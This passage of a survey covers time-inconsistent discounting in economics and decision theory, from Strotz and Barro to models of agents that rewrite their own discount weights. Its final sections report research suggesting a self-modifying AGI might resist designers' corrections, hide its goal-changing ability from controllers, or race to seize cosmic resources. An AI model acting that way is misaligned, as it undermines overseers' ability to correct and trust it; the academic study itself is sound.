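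Both outcomes are possible because the task has no last step. If it ended at step N, the self at N would take the reward, the self at N − 1 would wait for it, and the self at N − 2 would take it because nothing would come at the next step. This alternation continues back to the first self, who would take the reward if N is odd and wait if N is even.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that because the first self moves first, it could choose between the equilibria and would prefer the one that pays 2/3. But the second self would then have the same reason to switch to the other equilibrium and wait for 3/4. If every self could choose afresh, the agent would again postpone forever. They call the question of how players might settle on an equilibrium "surprisingly understudied", and count the problem as another reason to give agents time-consistent weights.

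### Strotz's rate and Pollak's correction

Strotz thought that consistent planning had a much simpler outcome. He returned to the consumer who has a fixed stock to use up, and supposed that each self controls consumption over a very short interval. Within the interval it spreads a given amount in the best way by its own weights. Every delay inside the interval is close to zero, so as the interval shrinks, only the discount rate at zero delay matters:

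m′(t)/m(t) = −D′(0),

where m(t) is marginal utility at date t. This is the condition that an exponential discounter with a rate of −D′(0) would satisfy. Strotz concluded that the consumer should replace its true discount function with the exponential curve that touches it at the present moment, and then maximise. A hyperbolic consumer would behave as if it always discounted at k, the highest rate on its curve.

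Strotz's argument holds fixed both the amount a self consumes over its interval and everything that happens afterwards. But a self that consumes less leaves more to later selves, who decide how to use it. Barro makes this point about saving in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*. A household cannot lower its consumption today and raise it on one chosen later date without changing it on any other date. To decide how much to consume now, it must work out how a change in its assets will affect consumption on every later date.

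In 1968 Robert Pollak gave a solution that takes this into account, which Encarnacion describes in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. The consumer reconsiders at a fixed set of dates. Pollak first finds the best path from the last date onward, for every stock the consumer might have left. He then works backward to the start, finding at each date the best path among those that continue with the choices already found for later dates. Finally, he spaces the dates more and more closely. With logarithmic utility, for which marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption, the result is the path that a naive consumer would follow, and it differs from Strotz's.

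The consumer with 66 units to last three days, and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, has this kind of utility. Monday's self knows that Tuesday's self will divide whatever is left in the ratio 2 to 1, so leaving 1% more raises consumption by 1% on each later day. Those two days have a combined weight of 5/6, so Monday's self divides the stock between itself and its successors in the ratio 1 to 5/6, and uses 36 units.

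| Consumption | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made on Monday | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Naive consumer | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| Sophisticated consumer, by backward induction | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| Daily version of Strotz's rule | 37.7 | 18.9 | 9.4 |

The last row shows Strotz's plan, which applies the one-day discount factor of 1/2 between each day and the next. Tuesday's self would accept the plan, but Monday's self would not, because by its own weights it does better using only 36. The plan is therefore not an equilibrium.

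### A constant rate without patience

Barro applied the corrected reasoning to a household that lives forever, can save at the market rate of interest, and has logarithmic utility. Its wealth W consists of its assets and the present value of its future wages. Suppose that every later self consumes the same fraction of its wealth per year. If the present self leaves 1% more wealth, consumption will be 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic utility, each of these increases adds 0.01 units of utility, weighted by D(t), so an extra unit of wealth is worth ∫D(t)dt/W to the present self. An extra unit of consumption now is worth 1/c. Setting the two equal gives

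c/W = 1/∫D(t)dt,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The result is constant, as the argument assumed, so the plan is an equilibrium. An exponential household with discount rate ρ would consume the fraction ρ of its wealth, so 1/∫D(t)dt is the effective discount rate, the constant rate that would produce the same behaviour.

The effective rate is also an average of the discount rates at all delays, weighted by D(t), so it must lie between the lowest and the highest of them. Strotz had chosen the rate at zero delay, which is the highest if impatience falls with delay.

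The discount function D(t) = 1/(1 + t)², with time in years, has a discount rate of 2/(1 + t), which starts at 200% a year and falls toward zero. The integral of D(t) is 1, so the effective rate is 100% a year. The table shows how fast a household with this discount function would use up its wealth if it had no wages and earned no interest.

| Household | Initial consumption per year, as a share of wealth | Wealth left after 1 year | Wealth left after 10 years |
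|---|---|---|---|
| Present self's plan, if later selves obeyed it | 100% | 50% | 9.1% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Strotz's rule | 200% | 14% | almost nothing |

In equilibrium, the household follows a plan that an exponential discounter would also follow, and it never departs from it. Yet each self would like the later ones to be far more patient than they will be. The household's long-run discount rate is zero, but this has little effect on its behaviour because each self applies the high short-run rate to its own consumption. Because the household foresees what its later selves will do, it behaves as if it discounted at a constant rate, but it is still impatient and its discount function is unchanged.

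With logarithmic utility, foresight does not change the household's behaviour. The fraction that later selves consume drops out of the calculation, so a household with mistaken expectations about them would consume the same amount. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, complained that naive behaviour makes no sense in retrospect from any point of view, but in this case the sophisticated agent behaves the same way. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls the plan they both follow "effectively consistent", because a consumer with unchanging preferences could have chosen it.

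In one of Barro's examples, a household's discount rate starts at 52% a year and falls toward 2%, with half of the excess over 2% gone in about 17 months. The household behaves as if it discounted at a constant 5.2%, its effective rate. This is close to the long-run rate because the household still gives considerable weight to distant dates. For a quasi-hyperbolic household whose first period is very short, the effective rate is approximately ρ/β, where ρ is the long-run rate. If ρ is 2% and β is between 1/2 and 2/3, the effective rate is 3% to 4%. An economist who saw only the household's saving could not tell it from an exponential household with that rate. Barro suggests comparing societies in which people have different means of committing themselves.

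The formula fails for the standard hyperbolic function 1/(1 + t), because its integral is infinite and the household would have to consume nothing. A similar calculation works if the household has a known lifetime. With 50 years left, it would consume its wealth at a yearly rate of 1/ln 51, or about 25%, and the rate would rise as the time left shrank.

Encarnacion thought Pollak's procedure unnecessary, since a consumer who wants a consistent plan can adopt an exponential discount function at the start. He argued that Strotz had chosen the wrong exponential function, with a rate based only on the immediate future. In his view, the consumer should choose the one that gives the present the same share of total weight as the original discount function did. Over an infinite horizon, this gives a rate of 1/∫D(t)dt, the same as Barro's. But Encarnacion's consumer has to change how it discounts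 and keep to the change, which is a form of self-modification, whereas Barro's selves go on discounting as before.

*Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) confirms Barro's formula using a stricter definition of equilibrium in continuous time. A self that acts only for an instant cannot affect the capital stock, so nothing it does would count as a profitable deviation. Ekeland and Lazrak therefore let each self control a short interval and ask whether it would gain by deviating, per unit of time, as the interval shrinks. This resembles Strotz's device, except that later selves respond to the stock they inherit.

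They also show how much their result depends on logarithmic utility. More generally, let utility from consumption c be c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ), where a higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption and θ = 1 gives logarithmic utility. If the interest rate is constant, there is still an equilibrium in which a quasi-hyperbolic consumer consumes a constant share of wealth, but the consumer's effective discount rate depends on the interest rate. With θ = 2, ρ = 2% and β = 1/2, their formula implies that the consumer behaves like an exponential discounter with a rate of 3.3% if the interest rate is 2%, and 4.3% if it is 5%. An observer who saw interest rates change could therefore distinguish this consumer from an exponential discounter.

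### Generations and savers

*On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (Phelps and Pollak, 1968) models a game between generations with quasi-hyperbolic weights, each of which decides how much of its inheritance to consume. As *Perfect and total altruism* (2008) notes, Phelps and Pollak called the case with β = 1 "perfect altruism", in which a generation prefers itself to the next only as much as it prefers the next to the one after. With β below 1, each generation wants its successors to save more than they will but cannot make them.

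In a version with logarithmic utility, where β is 0.5 and δ is 0.8, later generations have a combined weight of 2, so each generation consumes a third of what it inherits. This is its best choice whatever share the others consume. But if a generation could set one share for itself and all its successors, it would choose 3/13, or about 23%. Every generation would be better off under that rule than in the equilibrium, and the later ones would gain most because they would also inherit more. Without a way to enforce the rule, each generation would consume a third even if the others kept to 23%.

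Laibson's 1997 model applies these weights to a single consumer who can hold liquid and illiquid assets. The consumer can spend liquid savings at once, but must decide to sell an illiquid asset, such as a house, one period before receiving the money. No self can dictate what later selves do, but each can influence them by choosing how to divide the wealth it leaves between the two kinds of asset.

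Suppose that a consumer with logarithmic utility has 80 units for three periods, β is 1/2, δ is 1 and there is no interest. The first self consumes 40 and wants the next two to consume 20 each. If the remaining 40 is liquid, the second self consumes 26.7 and leaves 13.3. If the first self puts 20 into the illiquid asset, the second has only 20 to spend, because the money from a sale will not arrive until the third period, and the first self's plan succeeds. The plan fails if the second self can borrow against the asset, because it will borrow 6.7 and consume 26.7 as before.

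Laibson used the model to explain why people's spending closely follows their income even when they have considerable wealth, and why they spend liquid wealth more readily than illiquid wealth. He also suggested that easier credit had contributed to the fall in American saving by removing the protection that illiquid wealth had given them against overspending. A new financial service could therefore leave such consumers worse off even if they chose to use it.

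Large holdings of houses and pensions fit the model, but they are weak evidence that people want to constrain themselves. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, points out that people have other reasons to buy houses, as Laibson acknowledged, and that governments and employers may have designed tax-advantaged pensions as incentives to change people's behaviour. Tyson also objects that economists came to assume sophistication largely because earlier theorists had studied it. Those theorists were correcting Strotz's analysis and had not considered whether real savers are sophisticated.

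### When foresight helps and when it hurts

A sophisticated consumer may save more or less than a naive one, because foresight has two opposing effects. The sophisticated consumer knows that later selves will use savings less well than the present self would like, which makes saving less attractive. But this also means that the later selves the present self cares about will be short of consumption unless it leaves them more.

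In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) model consumers with a finite lifetime and utility of the form c^(1−θ)/(1 − θ). They prove that which consumer saves more depends on θ and not on the shape of the discount function. The sophisticated consumer saves at least as large a share of wealth as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. If θ is 1, the two save the same share, as Pollak found.

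The consumer with 66 units and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 illustrates both cases. If θ is 2, the sophisticated consumer uses 28.85 units on Monday and the naive one uses 28.89. If θ is 1/2, they use 48.69 and 48.49 respectively. These differences are tiny, but Groneck and colleagues find that they can be large in a model of a whole lifetime with plausible values of θ. The result does not always hold if labour income is risky or the consumer cannot borrow freely, because the share that later selves consume then depends on how much wealth they inherit.

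O'Donoghue and Rabin found larger differences for tasks that an agent does only once. In their examples, a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has four Saturdays on which to do a task. In one, the person chooses when to see a film, and the films showing on the four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13.

In one example, a person must miss one of four Saturday films to write a report. Missing the films costs 3, 5, 8 and 13 in turn, and the person gives future costs half weight. The benefit of the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday they choose, so the best choice is to miss the first film. On the first Saturday, the naive person compares a cost of 3 now with half of 5 and puts the report off, expecting to write it the next week. They do the same on the second and third Saturdays and end up missing the best film. The sophisticated person knows that they would put the report off on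 the third Saturday, so on the second they compare a cost of 5 with half of 13 and write it. Because they foresee this, they can safely wait on the first Saturday.

In the other example the person has a ticket for only one of the films, and the best choice is to wait for the last. The naive person waits until the third Saturday, when an immediate 8 is worth more than half of 13. The sophisticated person foresees this and knows they would go on the second Saturday, because 5 is more than half of 8. They therefore compare 3 with half of 5 on the first Saturday, and go then.

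| | Unbiased person | Naive person | Sophisticated person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film missed to write the report | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Film seen with the ticket | 13 | 8 | 3 |

In both examples the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin show that this holds generally in their model. Acting earlier helps when the cost is immediate, because the danger is delay, but it hurts when the reward is immediate, because the sophisticated person expects to give in later and so sees little point in holding out now.

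Even a slight bias can do great harm in this way. Suppose β is 0.95 and a task takes 5% more effort each day. The naive person puts it off every day, because doing it tomorrow seems to take only 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975, times as much effort as doing it today. If the deadline is 100 days after the first day, the task ends up taking 131 times as much effort. The sophisticated person does it within the first two days. If a reward grows by 5% a day instead, the naive person takes it one day before the deadline, while the sophisticated person reasons back from the deadline and takes it on the first day.

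These totals measure people's long-run interest and leave out β. He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, a survey of such models, doubt that any ranking of naive and sophisticated agents is meaningful, since the selves do not share a standard. But in the ticket example, the first self would do better by its own standard if it were naive. When sophisticated, it sees a film it values at 3. If naive, it would see the third film, which it values at 4. Becoming more aware of one's own inconsistency therefore does not always help, even by the standards of the self that becomes aware.

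### Ainslie's bargaining between selves

The sophisticated person with the ticket gives in because nothing they do now will affect their later choices. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people often face the same kind of temptation repeatedly, and treat each choice as a sign of how they will choose in future. Someone who has given up smoking may refuse a cigarette because smoking it would destroy their belief that they will refuse the next. Ainslie called the resulting policies personal rules, and compared them to the cooperation that can arise between players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

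The agent described earlier, with weights of 1/(1 + t), takes 16 at once because it values 30 a day later at only 15. Suppose the choice comes up every ten days, and the agent expects to make each later choice the same way it makes this one. For this choice and the next, it values always taking the early reward at 17.45 and always waiting at 17.5. For three choices, the totals are 18.2 and 18.9. The agent therefore prefers to wait when it considers its choices as a series.

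Grouping choices in this way helps a hyperbolic agent because the agent already prefers the larger reward in every choice except the most immediate one. It makes no difference to an exponential agent, for which each later pair of rewards has the same relative value as the first.

The present self still has to believe that its choice will affect later selves' choices. Suppose that every self waits as long as no earlier one has taken the early reward, and that after a single lapse all later selves take it. A self that lapsed first would gain 1 now but lose about 1.05 at the next choice alone, so no self does. After a lapse, waiting would not make later selves wait, so each self does best to take the 16. This strategy is therefore an equilibrium in which the agent always waits. But taking the early reward every time, whatever happened before, is also an equilibrium. So an agent with a given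 discount function can be patient or impatient, depending on how it expects its later selves to act.

The generations in Phelps and Pollak's model could maintain the 23% rule by similar means. If one generation consumed more, its successors would all go back to consuming a third. With the numbers above, a generation that broke the rule could at best get the outcome in which everyone consumes a third, which it values less than keeping the rule.

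Such rules can fail in several ways. Barro notes that equilibria based on punishment unravel if the horizon is finite. The self that faces the last choice has nothing to lose by taking the early reward, so the self before it has no rule to protect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self. A weaker incentive to wait also makes a rule harder to keep. If the later reward is 28, the agent gains 2 by lapsing, and it must take the next four choices into account for the loss to outweigh this gain. An agent that doubts whether it will face those choices, or whether it would keep the rule when it did, may not find the rule worth keeping.

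Each self would also like to take the 16 today and have the later selves wait, so it has a motive to treat today as an exception, perhaps because it is a birthday. Ainslie thought this was why people prefer rules with clear boundaries, such as never drinking at all, and why rules can make people rigid. After a lapse, every self would prefer to forgive it and start the rule again, but if the agent expects to do so, a lapse has little consequence and the rule does little to prevent one.

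It also matters why one choice predicts another. If later selves use the agent's past choices to decide whether the rule still holds, taking the 16 today changes what they will do. But if today's choice only reveals how weak the agent's will already was, taking the 16 predicts later lapses without causing them. Ainslie's explanation requires a causal effect, which he thought came from the agent's changing expectations of itself. Even then, an agent that keeps the rule still discounts hyperbolically and would break the rule as soon as it could do so without consequences.

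### Computing an equilibrium

An ordinary reinforcement-learning program calculates the value of a situation from the immediate reward and the value of the next situation. This shortcut fails if the agent's later selves weight rewards differently. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, Tuesday's self assigns a value of 9 to stopping on Tuesday, but Monday's self can't use this number and has to apply its own weights to the rewards. Standard programs also improve a policy one step at a time, relying on a proof that each change makes the whole policy better. When the selves disagree, a change that is better for one may be worse for another.

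*A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) proposes backward policy iteration, a method for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The method starts with the last decision and works back to the first. At each step it holds the later actions fixed, evaluates the consequences by the agent's preferences at that step, and looks for a better action. It accepts a change that improves the policy for a later self even if an earlier self is worse off. Lesmana and Pun prove that the method terminates if the number of choices is finite, and that the resulting policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

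They also derive two versions that learn from simulated experience. One is based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation, and the other adjusts a policy and its estimated value together. They test both on an investment problem in which the agent wants a high expected return and a low variance. This goal causes inconsistency even without discounting, because the agent measures variance from its current position.

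Lesmana and Pun argue that an agent acting for a person may do better with an equilibrium policy than with a plan it fixed at the start, because it can re-examine the policy later without wanting to abandon it. The agent needs to know how its later selves will judge outcomes. That assumption may be reasonable for a program whose designer has written down the discount function, but it is a strong one for people.

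If an agent can choose any amount to consume, rather than one of finitely many actions, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose the next self will save if it inherits more than 10 units and spend everything if it inherits 10 or less. If the present self wants to leave as little as possible while making sure the next one saves, it has no best choice, because there is no smallest amount above 10. Ekeland and Lazrak identify such jumps in later selves' behaviour as a basic difficulty for models with separate periods. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) build on an example by Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari to show that Strotz's consistent planning may be undefined when there are infinitely many options. They propose a well-defined approximation that an observer could not distinguish from consistent planning.

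More recent work has found conditions that avoid the problem. Groneck and colleagues prove that their model has exactly one equilibrium for any positive discount weights, because each self consumes a fixed share of its wealth and its behaviour never jumps. They also cite a 2023 finding by David Laibson and Peter Maxted that erratic jumps disappear from a standard model of saving under uncertainty if its periods are shorter than about two weeks.

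Without a final period, it is harder to show that there is only one equilibrium. Ekeland and Lazrak consider an economy run by a succession of planners, each of whom discounts at 2% a year for the next 50 years and ignores everything after that. Their conditions allow the economy to settle at any of a range of capital stocks, with returns on capital from just above 2% to 4%, and they could find no further condition to narrow the range. As the planners' horizon lengthens, the range shrinks towards the single return of 2% that an ordinary exponential discounter would reach.

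## Models of agents that can bind or rewrite their later selves

An agent that can bind its later selves does not have to accept the choices they would otherwise make. In the Monday example, the agent with weights of 1/(1 + t) values the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8 on Monday, so it would give up as much as 2 that day to make sure that it waits for the 30.

### What binding is worth

The amount the agent would give up to bind itself changes as the choice approaches. It would give up about 1.05 ten days before Tuesday, 2.17 two days before, and 2 one day before. In the last three and a half hours it would give up nothing, because by then it prefers the 16. On Tuesday it would give up as much as 1 to escape an earlier binding, so the agent needs a binding that is hard to undo and that it can make without giving up much.

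If the same choice comes up every ten days and every unbound self would take the 16, then on Monday the agent values binding itself for the first four choices at 2, 0.97, 0.58 and 0.41. A single act that settled all four would be worth almost 4. These values shrink only in inverse proportion to the delay, so their total grows without limit as more choices are added.

Binding is worth less when the selves disagree less. On Monday, the consumer with 66 units to last three days wants to use 36, 18 and 12, but without binding will use 36, 20 and 10. By Monday's weights, keeping to the plan is worth about 0.4% of the stock, or 0.3 of a unit, so a consumer who had to give up a whole unit for a locked cupboard would do better without it.

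### Keeping the weights of one date

In 2019 Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model in which an agent with time-inconsistent preferences could change them to make them consistent. They thought this was because people can seldom change their preferences much. Miller and Yampolskiy consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad abilities like a person's, that can edit its own utility function. It starts with weights of 1/(1 + t) and replaces them with

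1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the time since the change. At the moment of the change m is zero, so the weights are the same as before. A day later, with time measured in days, the agent gives that day a weight of 1/2 and the next day 1/3, exactly as it did when it made the change, so it waits for the 30 as planned.

These are the date-fixed weights described earlier, which Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows to be consistent. The agent has not become an exponential discounter. With a general k, its weights at time m after the change are 1/(1 + k(t + m)), and dividing by the weight of the present gives

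1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + km).

So the agent still discounts hyperbolically, but its discount parameter shrinks over time. At m years after the change, the parameter is k/(1 + km), which is also the agent's discount rate at zero delay. If k is 1 per year, this rate is 100% a year at the change, about 9% after 10 years and about 1% after 100. The delay at which a reward loses half its weight is 1 year, 11 years and 101 years at those three times.

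The agent keeps all of its present bias when it makes the change, which makes only its later selves more patient. If somebody offers it 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday, it takes the 16, before or after editing itself, because on Monday the 30 is worth only 15 to it. If the same offer comes every day, it takes the 16 on Monday and waits on every later day, because it still values the later offers as it did on Monday. Tuesday's offer is 8 against 10, Wednesday's is 5.3 against 7.5, and so on.

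No constant rate would serve Monday's self as well. Suppose Monday's self gave its successors a daily discount factor of 0.9. Tuesday's self, offered 16 on Tuesday or 20 on Wednesday, would wait for the 20, but Monday's self values these at 8 and 6.7 and so prefers the 16. Offered 16 in 100 days or 17 in 101, the later self would take the 16, but Monday's self prefers the 17. By the standards of Monday's self, the constant rate makes later selves too patient about the near future and too impatient about the far future. Lowering the factor enough to correct the first mistake would make the second worse, and raising it enough to correct the second would make the first worse.

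The new weights match those of Sozou's agent, which grows more patient because it learns that a risk is probably low. The rewritten agent grows more patient without learning anything, because an earlier self cared little about the difference between two days that were distant then but have now arrived.

### Where different discount functions lead

The same method works for any discount function. An agent that fixes its weights today will, after a time m, discount the immediate future at the rate it applies today at a delay of m. The table gives the discount rate from one day to the next for five agents that fix their weights on the same day.

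| Original weights | At the change | After 1 day | After 10 days | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 68% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Average of two exponentials, δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8 | 54% | 46% | 25.4% | 25% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day | 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Ten-day horizon, all ten days equal | 0% | 0% | no weights left | no weights left |

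The exponential agent has no reason to change, since its later selves already agree with it. After one day, the quasi-hyperbolic agent discounts at the constant rate set by δ, because β reduces the weight of all future days by the same proportion and so doesn't affect choices among them. An agent whose discount function is an average of exponentials approaches the lowest of their rates. The household in Barro's example behaves as if it discounted at 5.2% when it cannot bind itself, but would approach its long-run rate of 2% if it could.

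Rewriting can also make an agent less patient. Suppose a sliding agent gives successive days, starting with today, weights of 1, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/512. If it never rewrites itself, it will always discount the next day at 100%. If it fixes today's weights permanently, it will discount the next day at 700% tomorrow and at 3,100% the day after.

If the agent with a ten-day horizon fixes its weights, after ten days it will have no preference between any two courses of action. Lattimore and Hutter require an agent to give positive weight to at least one present or future date, so their model will no longer cover this agent. The self that makes the change loses nothing by its own standard, because it never cared about the time after the tenth day. But anyone who relies on the agent after that has reason to object.

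An agent that acts on its present preferences has no general tendency toward a constant discount rate or toward zero. The result depends on the tail of its discount curve, where a small difference can matter greatly. Multiplying hyperbolic weights by 0.999^t lowers them by only 3% at a delay of 30 days, but the agent's discount rate will then approach 0.1% a day instead of zero, which removes 97% of a reward's weight over ten years.

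*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation that offers a limited test of date-fixed weights. At each of 200 steps, a program chose between an immediate reward of 4 and a path that gave a reward of 1,000 after six steps. The program knew the environment exactly and planned by sampling possible futures. Always taking the small reward yielded 792 in total, and always following the long path yielded 33,000.

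With date-fixed weights of 1/t^1.01, where t is the program's age at the time of the reward, the program earned 15,412. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent adopts almost the same weights. The program took the small reward for about 100 steps, alternated for roughly the next 50, and then kept to the long path. The researchers detected no departures from its plans. A program with sliding hyperbolic weights and k = 1.8 planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start on the long path, but it never started. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

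The timing in this experiment probably reflects the approximate search as well as the discounting. At the first step, the weights 1/t^1.01 make the 1,000 worth about 164, compared with about 10 for taking 4 six times. A program that calculated exactly would therefore follow the long path from the start, without the 100 impatient steps. The hyperbolic results also suggest that the search affected the outcome, because the program was far-sighted for k above 1.8 and short-sighted for k below it, the reverse of what its weights imply.

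### Why the date of the change matters

With date-fixed weights, an agent's patience depends on the day it fixes them. Suppose two otherwise identical agents can each take a reward of 16 on Tuesday or wait for 30 on Wednesday. The agent that fixed its weights on Monday waits, while the one that fixed them on Tuesday takes the 16.

The first self with the power to rewrite its weights fixes them for all its successors. If that is Monday's self, Sunday's self would have fixed Sunday's weights but lacked the power. Tuesday's self would otherwise have fixed Tuesday's weights, but after Monday's change it shares Monday's ranking and has no wish to change anything. The date matters only because it determines which self has the power to make the change. The model does not address the philosophical question of whether that self has any right to do so.

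Miller and Yampolskiy define m inconsistently. When they introduce the formula, m is the time since the agent modified its preferences, but later they describe it as the time since the agent's creation. The two differ unless the agent modifies itself on the day it is created. If an agent created ten years ago, with k = 1 per year, adopted weights counted from its creation, its discount rate would drop from 100% to 9% that day. It would then save things that its present self wants to use at once. Judged by its present preferences, the agent does better to count from the day of the change.

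The formula also requires a reliable measure of elapsed time. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that under relativity, clocks run at different rates if one moves very fast or sits in a stronger gravitational field. Suppose an agent with k = 1 per year makes the change and sends a copy of itself on a fast journey. If 100 years pass at home and 10 for the traveller, their discount rates when they meet are about 1% and 9%, so they disagree about what to do next. Miller and Yampolskiy also suggest that a later self only partly bound by its predecessor's wishes might travel fast, or avoid doing so, to change how much time passes for it. An agent could reduce the problem by naming one clock in its new utility function, but it would then need to know that clock's reading.

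### Rewriting and goal preservation

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification, so it may seem strange that an agent would want to alter its own. An agent can usually best achieve a goal by making sure that its later self still has it. In an example from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), an agent that now loves books would do badly by its present goals if somebody gave it the goal of burning them.

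Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's utility function may refer to its own stored form, as when the agent wants the stored function to have the value zero. The function may take up so much storage that deleting unused parts is worthwhile. Or the agent may gain from showing others that it has changed. For example, an agent that acquires a taste for costly retaliation, and can prove it, may deter an attack. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this last case to an agent's dealings with itself. If later selves have different preferences, they are in some ways like other agents, and changing them can improve how they behave.

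But the rewrite can also count as goal preservation. A sliding agent can preserve either the formula by which it discounts or its present ranking of dated outcomes. The ranking will change as time passes if the formula stays the same, so an agent that wants to keep its ranking has to change the formula. Omohundro's argument concerns what the agent now wants to happen, so it favours keeping the ranking.

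Omohundro also thought that agents would remove weaknesses that others could exploit. Suppose our agent holds a right to 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a trader charges it 1.5 to swap this for 30 on Wednesday, and on Tuesday charges it 0.5 to swap back. The agent accepts both trades and has paid 2 to end up with the right it started with. A sophisticated agent would foresee the second trade and refuse the first. Our agent could also protect itself by fixing its weights by date, so the danger of exploitation gives it no reason to choose a constant rate.

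The best-known proofs that agents will not alter their goals do not cover time-inconsistent discounting. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will modify neither its utility function nor its discounting, but the proof first replaces the paper's general discount function with a constant factor γ per step. It then assumes that some new policy is better and carries this advantage forward to the next step, where γ cancels from both sides and leaves a contradiction. With hyperbolic weights measured from the present at each step, the agent compares later rewards differently today than it will tomorrow, so this cancellation fails.

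Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion under the same assumption. They considered agents that can switch to any policy or utility function at any step, and found that their behaviour depends on how they evaluate a switch:

| Agent | How it evaluates a switch | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have afterwards | Gives itself a function that awards full marks to everything |
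| Ignorant | By its present function, without foreseeing that the switch will change its actions | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present function, with the change in its actions taken into account | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its action at every later step will be as good by its original utility function as if it had never modified itself. This holds for every optimal policy, even if the agent breaks ties at random, whereas Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy has this property.

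If these agents discount hyperbolically, a hedonistic agent that could edit only its discount function would choose not to discount at all, because it would mistakenly judge the edit with the new weights instead of its current ones. A reward of 1 on each of three days is worth 1.83 with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, but 3 if every weight is 1. The edit therefore makes the agent's prospects look better without improving them. An ignorant agent would see no need for the edit, because it does not foresee that it will depart from its current plan.

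The realistic agent has a strict reason to rewrite itself, since its unmodified successor will act badly by its present weights. After one rewrite, it has no further reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues prove their theorem step by step, showing that a self that ranks outcomes as the first one did will choose a successor that does too. The proof requires this shared ranking, not a constant discount rate, so it should also hold for weights fixed to dates. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist designers who later want to correct its utility function. A rewritten agent would likewise resist correction of its time preference, even if its weights had run out or become absurdly steep.

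All these agents choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if they do not. An agent with the wrong constant discount factor loses no more when it can modify itself than when it cannot, because it keeps pursuing the same slightly wrong goal. But an agent that sometimes makes slightly suboptimal choices can lose far more. If each choice may fall short of the best by ε, the loss still to come at step t can be as large as

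ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the most that the agent could possibly gain. An error that the agent barely notices today may be a modification that does its harm much later, when today's discounting makes the harm look small. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, and by step 67 it is everything.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will reach it. They also assume exponential discounting. With date-fixed weights of 1/(1 + t) instead, the same reasoning gives a possible loss of ε(1 + t) from today's error. That loss grows only linearly with time and would be about 0.67 after 66 steps. An agent that cares more about the distant future has more reason to notice a modification that would ruin that future.

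### Reasons to leave the weights alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite itself, at least at first. One is the problem of measuring elapsed time. Another is that its designers may have locked its utility function. It may also wait in order to hide from the people who control it that it can change its goals. The last two reasons can prevent or delay the change, but they do not alter what the agent would choose if it were free to rewrite itself.

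An agent may also be too busy to edit its time preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that has just become extremely capable and wants to collect as much of the universe's resources as it can. As the universe expands, some of those resources move out of reach every nanosecond, so the AGI may put off even a very quick edit. This reason is weaker than it seems, because an agent that puts off the edit leaves each next step to a self with slightly different aims, and has to weigh that against the resources it would lose by stopping to edit. The reason holds only if the agent is in a hurry to do something that its present and later selves agree on.

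An agent may dislike changing itself, or value a trait that causes it trouble. Miller and Yampolskiy compare this to someone who is drawn to extremely charitable people but would not enjoy being married to one, because such a spouse often puts strangers first. This person could stop being annoyed only by no longer minding neglect, and might prefer to stay annoyed. If our agent gives its dislike of changing itself a value of 3, it will not rewrite itself for one choice worth 2, but it will for four such choices ten days apart, which are together worth almost 4.

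The remaining reason is that the agent may be able to bind its later selves in other ways, such as handing the decision to somebody else or arranging a fine. These are often easier than a rewrite but less flexible. Suppose there is a chance p that the agent will learn on Tuesday morning that Wednesday's payment has fallen through. If it has bound itself to wait, it then gets nothing, so on Monday it values the binding at 10(1 − p). If it stays unbound, it takes the 16 whatever happens, which it values at 8 on Monday. Binding is worse than staying unbound if p is above 0.2.

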